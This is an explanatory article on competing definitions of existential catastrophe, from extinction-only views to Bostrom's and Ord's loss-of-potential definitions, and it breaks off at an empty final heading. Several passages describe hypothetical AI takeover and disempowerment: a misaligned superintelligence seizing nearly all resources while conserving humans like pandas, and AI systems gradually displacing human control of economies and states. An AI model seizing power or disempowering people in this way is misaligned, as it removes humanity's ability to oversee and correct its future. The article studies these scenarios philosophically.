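# Definitions of existential catastrophe that count permanent human diminishment as failure

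## What the term covers and which outcomes are in dispute

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or ruins most of it for good. Human extinction is the standard example. Most writers on the subject also count some outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what humanity could have become, though they disagree about which ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

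A case from MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows the disagreement most clearly. In it, people build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that turns out to be misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers wanted. The AI takes nearly everything but conserves Homo sapiens, as humans have conserved giant pandas. MacAskill and Assadi call this an existential catastrophe even though humans don't go extinct.

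A panda in a reserve may be safe and well fed, but people decide whether the reserve grows, shrinks or closes, and the panda has no say in it and no way of getting one. MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which an AI conserves humans in a similar way, but they assume that the future it creates has a value near zero, which makes the case fairly easy to judge. It is harder to judge if the conserved humans live good lives, perhaps a billion of them at a time, for as long as the Earth stays habitable. That future may be worth close to nothing compared with a civilisation spread over many galaxies, yet look rather good compared with the world today.

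### The event, its chance, and the kinds of event

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. A world can therefore face high existential risk without ever suffering an existential catastrophe. Specialists often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that gives each global pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of causing "an existential risk". Taken literally, this can't be right, because any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie presumably meant that each such pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

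A related mistake is to treat a high probability of an outcome as the outcome itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a low estimated chance of survival is not extinction, and that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible. No one has to argue that extinction is permanent, but anyone who calls a bad arrangement an existential catastrophe while people are still alive has to explain why they would never escape it.

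Extinction means that no living human remains, so a virus that killed seven billion people and spared the rest would not cause it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, the philosopher Greaves (2023) specifies "premature" extinction, because the universe will not support life forever and a humanity that lasted as long as physics allowed would not have suffered a catastrophe in any useful sense.

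In a collapse, some people survive but their civilisation does not. Greaves gives the example of an all-out nuclear war or a pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns. The death toll alone does not determine whether a collapse is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one spares the knowledge and coordination that rebuilding requires.

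Stagnation can happen without a disaster. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), whose definition is based on humanity's potential, mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so that progress permanently levels off somewhere above the present level. Bostrom also classifies unrecovered collapse as stagnation. In both cases humanity survives but never reaches what he calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

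Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide or correct the course of their collective future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. In this scenario, firms and governments replace people with AI systems that do the work better. States come to rely on taxes on AI profits rather than on their citizens' labour, and so have little incentive to represent those citizens. People might keep the vote, and even a generous income, but neither would give them much influence.

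Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent disempowerment" only where humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic means of regaining it. They add that people in this condition might be numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines is not enough for disempowerment, since people delegate to pilots, surgeons and software every day and can change the arrangement when it goes wrong.

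These kinds can overlap. Survivors of a collapse might also live under rulers whom they can never remove. Sienicki and Sienicki handle this by defining the existential event as a union, that is, as the occurrence of at least one of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of agency:

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

$P(E)$ is therefore at least as large as the probability of extinction alone, and it may be much larger if survivors are likely to end up powerless. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of every concrete future and still report different figures for existential risk, because one of them includes more kinds of future in $E$.

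The word "existential" conveys little of this, since most people will hear it as a threat to existence. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the word suits extinction but doesn't suggest the loss of a desirable future for people who are still alive. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint, but she also offers the reply that a flourishing future would fail to exist. Scholarly usage adds to the confusion. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, sets out the broad definition but then considers only scenarios that bear on extinction. It therefore uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, and a reader who started partway through would pick up only the narrow meaning.

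Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this definition rests on ethical assumptions most people do not share. If they are right, the public may hear a warning about death when the speaker means that humanity could fall short of an ideal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever the term fits, since everyone understands it, but outcomes other than extinction still need a name.

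### Four ideas that the definitions rely on

The expected value of the future is the average value of the possible futures, with each one weighted by its probability:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 40% chance of one worth nothing, so the expected value is 60. If a dictator then takes over the world and the chance of the good future drops to 5%, the expected value drops to 5, although nobody yet knows which future will come about.

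Totalism is the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the size of the future population matters a great deal. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any given time for a billion years, there would be at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. His lower bound for biological human life in the accessible universe is $10^{34}$ life-years, or about $10^{32}$ lives of a century each.

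On person-affecting views, this way of counting is mistaken, because an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and someone who never exists cannot lose anything. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but on these views it is much less clear whether the absence of all later generations would make it worse. Greaves does not try to settle what people who hold these views should say about extinction overall.

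Lock-in is the process by which an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. Until now, rulers have died and their successors have changed course, which has limited how long such arrangements last. MacAskill and Assadi argue that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) could remove this limit, because a system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. They think some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

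### Five test outcomes

Any definition of existential catastrophe implies whether each of the following five outcomes counts as one, even if the people who adopt it have not considered that outcome. The discussion of each definition below explains which outcomes it counts.

| Outcome | Who lives | How well | Who decides | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept humanity | About a billion people on Earth, with AI systems holding everything else | Safely and in comfort | AI systems | For humans, only what the AI systems allow |
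| Human-run plateau | Humans | Well | Humans | Laws, customs and culture, but technology stops for good far below what is possible |
| Locked-in dictatorship | Humans, under one worldwide regime | Poorly, for most people | The regime | Almost nothing, with little or no chance of an overthrow |
| Small free share | Humans on a small remainder of the universe's resources, with AI systems holding most | As well as humans can manage with their share | Humans over their share, AI systems over the rest | Everything within the human share, technology included |
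| Successor world | AI systems, with few humans or none | AI lives are worth living | AI systems | Whatever the AI systems choose to develop |

The outcomes are permanent by stipulation, except for the dictatorship, where the chance of escape may be slightly above zero. This is artificial, because people living through any of them would have a hard time finding out that it was permanent. But stipulating permanence separates the question of whether an outcome would be a catastrophe from the question of whether anyone could know that it had arrived.

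Kept humanity is the hard version of the panda case. It is also close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms, through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, while almost all economic activity comes to serve AI operations unrelated to human needs. This could happen suddenly or slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow scenarios, contrasts them with conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. The two routes are equivalent under a definition based only on the final state, but may not be under one that depends on whether people agreed to the change.

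In the human-run plateau, humans govern themselves instead of being ruled by AI, but their development is still limited. They can throw out a government, rewrite a constitution or take up a new religion, but they will never settle other star systems or reshape their own biology. Toby Ord, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, imagines a similar case, an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. Comparing the plateau with kept humanity is useful because people live well in both, but humans are in charge only in the plateau. Someone who judges the two differently probably cares about self-government for its own sake, while someone who judges them alike may care mostly about how much a civilisation eventually achieves.

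In the locked-in dictatorship, a few humans run the world and most people have poor lives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe two versions. In one, mass surveillance rules out any rebellion, and the regime lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. In the other, humanity keeps a slight chance of escape. The two versions may look almost the same to the people living in them, but a definition that requires permanent loss can have trouble classifying the second, because humanity might still escape.

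In the small free share, as in kept humanity, AI systems own nearly everything. But here people govern themselves and keep developing, and even a small part of the accessible universe could be vast by present standards. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a related possibility, that groups with different values divide up space. They suggest that star systems may be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division could last indefinitely. Humanity's small share might then be secure but never grow.

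Judging the successor world involves weighing the welfare of AI systems. Greaves argues that the replacement of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and whether any AI system could have it is an open question. In this outcome, the successors' lives are assumed to be worth living, so that the argument can be about whether those lives would make up for the loss of human ones.

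## The view that only extinction should count

According to Greaves, most of the literature defines existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential. A narrower definition counts only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord phrase it as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They reject this definition, though they grant that it follows a natural division and is easy to understand. There are other arguments for it as well.

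### The case for the narrow definition

Anyone who claims that an event has destroyed humanity's potential needs to say how much of that potential must be lost and how sure we must be that it won't come back. Cremer and Kemp complain that users of the broad definitions have not answered these questions, so whether a risk counts as existential depends on whether the person judging it shares the researcher's assumptions. Counting only extinction avoids most of this problem, because we can tell whether people are still alive without a theory of the ideal future.

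The boundary of extinction is slightly unclear, because a species can be past saving before its last member dies. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that below a certain population humans would lack the genetic diversity to persist, and that this minimum may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. People could therefore disagree about whether a disaster that left 5,000 survivors had already doomed the species. Research could narrow this biological disagreement, but it is much less likely to settle what humanity ought to become.

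The narrow definition also gives scientists something to study. *Extinction of the human species* covers only what could kill everyone and how likely that is, and it gives numbers for natural hazards. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of an impact by one that size in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The survival record of the genus Homo suggests that natural hazards of all kinds have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate a similar figure for a permanent technological plateau.

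On engineered pandemics and AI, however, the review can offer little besides expert judgement, so a clear question doesn't guarantee a good answer. No one would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so forecasters who want a question that people can settle have to use a numerical threshold instead.

Greaves points out that extinction definitions are the only existing ones that are purely descriptive, using no evaluative terms such as "value" or "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a descriptive definition might have advantages, and one possible reason is that scientists often avoid open value judgements. She is not convinced, because researchers could use an evaluative definition to decide which events deserve attention and then study those events (a lock-in involving AI, for example) in neutral language.

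The public is also more likely to understand "extinction", so Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the word wherever it fits, even though they reject the narrow definition. They add that the rival definitions agree on most cases. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". A pollster would struggle to ask the public about Bostrom's definition in the same way, although the survey doesn't prove that all the respondents understood "extinction" to mean the same thing.

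The broad term causes mistakes. Toby Ord has estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, and Cremer and Kemp report that the media repeatedly present this as the chance of extinction. Scholars make the same mistake. *Extinction of the human species* describes Ord's one in ten figure for unaligned AI as a likelihood of extinction, whereas Torres correctly describes it as a figure for existential catastrophe, of which extinction is one type.

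If governments are to act on the concept, it probably matters most that people with different ideals can accept it. Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree on avoiding extinction but may disagree far more beyond that. A transhumanist, who hopes people will overcome their biological limits, may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else may see faster progress as the danger, but both can oppose human extinction.

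The complaint that "existential risk" is a bad name leads to a similar argument. Most ethical outlooks give people a reason to prevent extinction, but the case for preventing permanent stagnation depends on what the future ought to contain and how good that would be. If advocates present the two as one problem, a listener who doesn't care about filling galaxies with people may dismiss both. On this argument, advocates should discuss stagnation separately and be open about the ethical views that make it seem so bad. A finer division would also separate collapse from plateaus, because far more outlooks condemn a collapse than a plateau.

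### How deep the agreement goes

Torres identifies a "consensus view", on which human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Even most philosophers who would prefer a world without humans seem to accept this view. But people who accept it disagree about what else, if anything, is bad about extinction.

According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while humanity is dying out. Further-loss views add that being extinct is also bad, for instance because later generations never get to live. The difference matters if everyone freely decides not to have children. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in this, but the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable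 crimes".

Many people who agree that extinction is bad have no reason to draw a line there, which is a problem for the narrow definition that counts only extinction. On an equivalence view, a disaster that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people only because it kills more of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the last 1% made an enormous difference, because their deaths would also end everything humanity could still have become. But a permanent tyranny or a permanent return to subsistence would also destroy much of that future, so Parfit's reason for treating extinction as special is a reason to count some other outcomes too.

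Hans Jonas, whom Torres also discusses, offers a better foundation. He held that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would disappear with them. A tyranny, however cruel, leaves such creatures in existence. Someone who agrees with Jonas has a principled reason to separate extinction from all other catastrophes, but the definition then depends on a particular philosophy and no longer on what nearly everyone accepts.

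### Repairing the definition

Greaves begins with the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. Humanity can't survive once the universe becomes uninhabitable, so this definition would make an existential catastrophe inevitable. She therefore restricts it to *premature* extinction.

The word "species" causes another problem. If humans evolved until their descendants belonged to a different species, Homo sapiens would be gone without anything having gone wrong. Greaves thinks the same may be true if intelligent and sentient AI systems replace humans, though that is a separate dispute. She therefore considers changing "human species" to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

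Greaves settles on the premature extinction of *Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life*. "Earth-originating" is used instead of "on Earth" to include people who have moved to other planets. If they were living just as well there when Earth became uninhabitable, no such life would remain on Earth, but location has no moral importance in itself. Removing "on Earth" without replacing it would create the opposite error, since the death of everyone here wouldn't count if an unrelated alien civilisation existed elsewhere in the universe.

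Each change removes a wrong verdict, but the result is harder to apply than her original version. In a world of machines, one would have to know whether the machines were sentient, which is harder to tell than whether there are people. It can also be difficult to judge whether an extinction is premature. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within several billion years, and whether extinction at that point would be premature depends on whether humanity could have left.

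The repairs also make the public's agreement less secure. Torres (2025) writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean that Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever, while many futurists count successors as human, even entirely nonbiological ones. Two people could both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants to preserve the species and the other would be glad to see it replaced. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns likewise finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what "humanity" means.

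Separate terms for the different kinds of extinction would help. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which the species dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it also leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity. Greaves' plain version is about terminal extinction. The public understands this version best, but it doesn't survive her objections. Her repaired version is closer to final extinction, but it also covers some cases of normative extinction because it requires intelligence and sentience.

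### The regime and the supervolcano

None of these repairs helps with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, in which an inescapable dictatorship lasts until a supervolcano wipes out humanity by ending agriculture. Under the narrow definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. They object that most of the damage was done thousands of years earlier, when the regime became inescapable. After that, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

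A defender might date the catastrophe to the takeover, since a free humanity could have stored more food or settled other planets, which would make the takeover one of the causes of the extinction. But this reply depends on the eruption. Suppose instead that the regime is very good at survival, keeps enormous granaries, and rules over miserable people for as long as physics allows. The takeover then causes no premature extinction, so on this view there is no existential catastrophe at any date. Greaves gives a less dramatic case, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

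A more promising reply is that we can use other words for other evils. We can call the regime a permanent tyranny, say that it is as bad as extinction, and try just as hard to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp propose a similar division, in which scientists would study extinction risks and catastrophic risks, while a separate inquiry called "existential ethics" would compare different forms of society. They suggest that this inquiry could begin by specifying the dystopias that we should avoid according to most theories of value.

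The reply is easiest to test in cases where reducing one danger increases another. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance and policing as protection against destructive technologies, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 1% but raise the chance that humanity survives under permanent tyranny from 1% to 10%. Existential risk would then fall by two thirds if only extinction counts, but rise from 4% to 11% if both outcomes count.

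The defender can say that a good adviser would report both pairs of numbers, and that adding them together hides the question of how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. This seems right, but whoever makes the decision still has to compare the two, and will want a term for outcomes about as bad as extinction. Greaves similarly responds that people who dislike the word "existential" for this purpose have a reason to choose a different term for the broader concept, but that the concept still needs a definition.

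The broader concept is more useful to people who don't consider extinction enormously bad. Greaves mentions person-affecting views, on which the absence of later generations may not matter much, and views that strongly prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Others believe that humans harm animals so much that our early extinction would be a net benefit, even on a simple sum of welfare. All of these people are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a huge catastrophe. If they adopted the narrow definition, their term for the worst events would include extinction, which they don't consider so bad, and exclude such a takeover.

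Of the five test outcomes, only the successor world could count as an existential catastrophe under the narrow definition. If no humans are left, it counts under the version that mentions the human species, but not under Greaves' repaired version as long as the AI systems are intelligent and sentient. The small free share and the human-run plateau do not count because people are alive in both. Many would agree with excluding the plateau. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would equate a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress with extinction in a nuclear war.

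Under the narrow definition, the locked-in dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe, for the same reason that the plateau is not, although most people's lives in it are poor. Kept humanity is not one either, and it may even rank above outcomes in which humans govern themselves, because AI systems might protect a billion people from asteroids and pandemics better than those people could protect themselves. In that case, permanently taking self-government away from humanity would count as reducing existential risk.

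## The view that destroying humanity's potential counts

The concept of existential risk has always covered more than extinction. Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks* introduced the term and defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A regime that no one could ever overthrow might fit this definition even if it never killed anyone.

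Bostrom reached the definition by classifying risks according to their scope and intensity. Scope is the group a risk affects, which can be one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or learn to cope, and terminal if the risk kills them or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison can be terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement can be terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is terminal for all of humankind. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

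Ten years later Bostrom revised the definition in the paper that explains technological maturity. The new definition says an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity. A civilisation that reached maturity, achieved a reasonably large part of what it could, and then died with the universe would be what Bostrom calls an existential success. The word "desirable" makes it explicit that some lost possibilities don't matter, such as humanity's potential to become a civilisation of torturers.

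Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By this he means getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Ord does not set a precise threshold for how much of humanity's potential must be destroyed, but in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he requires that the greater part is gone and "very little remains". He includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to the definition to make this clear. An event that permanently destroyed a third of humanity's potential would then fall outside the definition, though it could still matter a great deal. Ord also deliberately leaves open how a set of possible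 futures determines our potential, which makes losses hard to measure.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, some of them named after T. S. Eliot's line "Not with a bang but a whimper". In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer and have much greater mental and physical capacities.

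In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, the first person to have their mind transferred to a computer might become far more intelligent than everyone else, stop others from doing the same, and remake the world to suit their own preferences. In a *whimper*, which happens more slowly, a posthuman civilisation evolves until the things we value have disappeared or nearly disappeared, perhaps because those who spend resources on play and other unproductive activities lose out to competitors who don't.

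Life in one of Bostrom's crunches could be comfortable. He imagines a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses surveillance or mind control to make its government permanent. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type. Huxley's world government breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug, so most of them would probably say they are happy. Their world is still a crunch, because crunches are defined by what humanity can no longer become.

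An existential disaster also does not require anyone to be at fault. In the crunch that Bostrom calls technological arrest, the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. He accepts the implication that humanity would have suffered an existential disaster if it had never developed technological civilisation. He holds that technology creates the greatest existential risks, but that without it we would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster.

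Bostrom later replaced these classes with four others, which depend on technological maturity instead of posthumanity.

| Class | What happens | Forms it can take | Value judgement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | – | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, or an endless cycle of collapse and recovery | No |
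| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and no one can feasibly put it right | Unconsummated (humanity never puts its technology to good use) or ephemeral (a good start that is bound to degenerate) | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | – | Yes |

Crunches roughly correspond to permanent stagnation and shrieks to flawed realization, but the whimpers are split between two categories. A civilisation that splinters into factions and wastes the resources of space in a race to colonise it counts as an ephemeral realization. Bostrom had also listed conquest by aliens as a whimper, and he suggests in the later paper that hostile outsiders may be the main source of subsequent ruination.

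### A happy plateau is still stagnation

The last column of the table implies that a future counts as permanent stagnation if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, regardless of how people live. The human-run plateau is therefore permanent stagnation, even if its people live long, contented lives in peace and govern themselves wisely.

Bostrom thinks a mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers that run copies of human brains or entirely artificial minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly, whether or not it chooses to. A society that could settle the galaxy but prefers to stay at home and write poetry is therefore mature, although it might still be a flawed realization if it wastes its abilities. A society that lived in exactly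 the same way because it had permanently lost the ability to go further would have stagnated.

Bostrom's definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, though he expects that most of them will be. One existential catastrophe might prevent another that would have been worse. Suppose a world is certain to fall under a permanent and cruel tyranny, but a failure of technology leaves it on a happy plateau instead. The plateau is still an existential catastrophe, but people should be very glad of it. Such cases are slightly awkward for anyone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb of maximising the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs.

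The descriptive test also doesn't fully fit the rest of the paper. The general definition is about potential for *desirable* development, and we can't tell whether a development is desirable from the level of technology alone. Bostrom also assigns existential risks a "crushing" severity, which he explains as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. People on a happy plateau suffer no reduction compared with today and are worse off only than the people who might have lived instead.

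A claim about value connects the test to the definition. Bostrom argues that a civilisation could use mature technology to create vast numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives, so losing the chance of maturity is, at first sight, an enormous loss. Someone who rejects this claim could agree that the plateau is permanent stagnation but deny that humanity has lost any desirable potential.

Bostrom doubts that a plateau would last, because the longer the period we consider, the more likely humanity is to either advance towards maturity or collapse and perhaps die out. The human-run plateau counts as an existential catastrophe only because it is assumed to be permanent.

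### The arithmetic behind "drastic"

Kept humanity consists of about a billion people at a time, on a planet that may stay habitable for another billion years:

$$10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years} = 10^{18} \text{ life-years}$$

Bostrom arrives at the same minimum for humanity on Earth, which he expresses as $10^{16}$ lives.

For his lower bound of $10^{34}$ biological life-years in the accessible universe, he assumes that one star in a thousand has room for a billion people for a billion years, so each habitable planet supplies $10^{18}$ life-years. Working backwards, there must be about $10^{16}$ such planets, and kept humanity has one of them:

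$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{34}} = 10^{-16}$$

That is one part in ten million billion. Its share is far smaller if minds can run on computers. Bostrom takes from the futurist Robert Bradbury an estimate that a star could power $10^{42}$ operations per second, and he assumes that a human brain performs $10^{17}$. One star could then run $10^{25}$ minds at a time. Over an average stellar lifetime of five billion years, it would support about $5 \times 10^{34}$ life-years, which is more than the biological estimate for the entire accessible universe. For all the stars together, Bostrom's lower bound is $10^{54}$ life-years:

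$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{54}} = 10^{-36}$$

These shares are so small that the vagueness of the threshold hardly matters. Even if Bostrom overestimated the number of habitable planets by a factor of a billion, a kept humanity would still have only one ten-millionth of the biological potential. Ord gives more modest figures, trillions of years and billions of worlds, but one world among billions is still a tiny share.

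The result depends much more on whether people can ever settle space. If they can't, the $10^{18}$ life-years of kept humanity equal Bostrom's minimum for Earth, and would be a tenth of the potential if the planet could sustain ten billion people instead of one billion. Anyone who still called kept humanity a drastic loss could no longer appeal to the number of lives, and would have to argue that the lives were much worse than they could have been or that self-government has great value in itself.

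The conclusion depends less on digital minds. Including them changes the figure from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-36}$, provided that they are conscious and their welfare counts morally as much as ours. Someone who thinks computers could never have experiences can leave them out and still conclude that nearly everything is lost.

The calculation also relies on totalism, which person-affecting views reject. Bostrom replies that we should care about the long run even on a person-affecting view, because individuals in a mature civilisation could have unlimited lifespans, and how much life they could have would depend on the physical resources they controlled.

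This reply helps only the people who live long enough to benefit. Bostrom had noticed in 2002 that the definition changes a lot if "desirable" refers especially to people alive now. On that reading, a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be an existential disaster unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or the dead were widely frozen for later revival, because almost everyone now alive would have died before it. The 150,000 deaths each day would already be part of a potentially existential disaster. Bostrom left open whether to read the word this way.

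Both fractions also count only the kept humans and set the value of everything else in the universe at zero, which may be wrong if the AI systems that control the rest have lives of their own.

### Present-day Hanoi, everywhere and forever

Ord's category of dystopia is broader than the ordinary one and can include a happy plateau, which few people would call a dystopia. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* explains that he divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an *enforced* dystopia, some inhabitants want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants it. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens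 hate the system, but each obeys for fear of the others.

In a *desired* dystopia, most people want to live as they do. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or have people who deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines can't feel. The inhabitants' approval counts for little here, because they may be wrong about what they have lost. Kept humanity could be a desired dystopia if its people are satisfied, or an enforced one if they resent the AI systems that rule them.

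The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation devoid of *most* value, so whether a world qualifies depends on how much value was possible. It notes that, under classical utilitarianism, a world optimised for positive experience would be enormously better than one where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian might therefore have to call the second world a dystopia if it became permanent.

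In *Is democracy a fad*, Garfinkel (2021) predicts that dictatorship will probably become the standard form of government again, partly because automation could make labour less valuable and so give elites less reason to accept democracy. In the discussion that followed, he cautioned against imagining a dystopia. He said that most people today live under dictatorial governments, and that the average person in Hanoi does not feel they are living through a catastrophe.

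A reader replied that if everywhere were like present-day Hanoi forever, that would very plausibly be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, given some plausible moral and empirical views. The reader added that this did not mean Hanoi was awful by present-day standards, or even that they would hate to live there.

The example doesn't depend on Vietnam's politics, since Copenhagen everywhere and forever would also count as a failure. Eight billion people on Earth for a billion years would have about $10^{19}$ life-years, which is $10^{-15}$ of Bostrom's biological estimate. If "everywhere" instead included every habitable planet in the accessible universe, humanity would have as many biological lives as it could. Whether that future was a failure would then depend on whether digital minds count and on how much better a life can be than a good life in Copenhagen, which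 no one knows. Critics take examples like this as a reason to reject the ideal of the future that the word "potential" implies.

### The case for so demanding a standard

People who accept the standard can defend it without relying entirely on $10^{54}$ life-years. Bostrom's 2002 example of a life sentence also gives it some support, because we can tell that a prisoner has lost something enormous even if the prison is comfortable and we have no idea what they would have done with their freedom.

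The comparison is weaker for people who grow up in kept humanity and may never aspire to anything else. An analogy from Ord, which Convergence Analysis also quotes, fits them better. If parents choose not to educate their child, the child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may lock in a catastrophic result. Even if the child never finds out what it missed, we would still say that it lost a great deal. But we can say this because we know other people who went to school. We have no other humanity to compare with a whole species, so we have to compare its life with one that nobody has seen.

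Bostrom offers a different argument, based on our uncertainty about what is valuable. We may not know which outcomes would be a great success for humanity, or even be able to imagine the best ones, so we have reason to preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and pursue it. A civilisation stuck on a plateau might conclude after ten thousand years of philosophy that it ought to create new kinds of minds or settle other worlds, but be unable to do either. The argument doesn't assume that a vast future is better than a small one, only that we might discover that it is, so it carries less weight with someone who is already confident that a small future is good enough.

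Agreement is not enough, for the same reason. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed.

He also compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket burned just enough fuel to hover, it would stay in place longer but crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, a humanity that stops developing might look more sustainable than one that keeps taking risks with new technology, but it might be unable to survive once the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

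Some ethical views give a reason to protect humanity's potential without adding up welfare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes the hope for a more just society, the search for knowledge, and the traditions that people pass on to their children. Bostrom infers that Adams would have a strong reason to avoid any event that ended the project or drastically limited how far it could develop.

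Adams's view, however, makes the plateau look less bad than the arithmetic does. People on a human-run plateau can still pursue justice, study history, make art and raise children who carry on these pursuits. Kept humanity might preserve less of the project, since AI systems decide what humans may change. Someone who counts only life-years would see almost no difference between the two, because each has one or a few billion people on one planet.

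### When AI systems reach maturity in humanity's place

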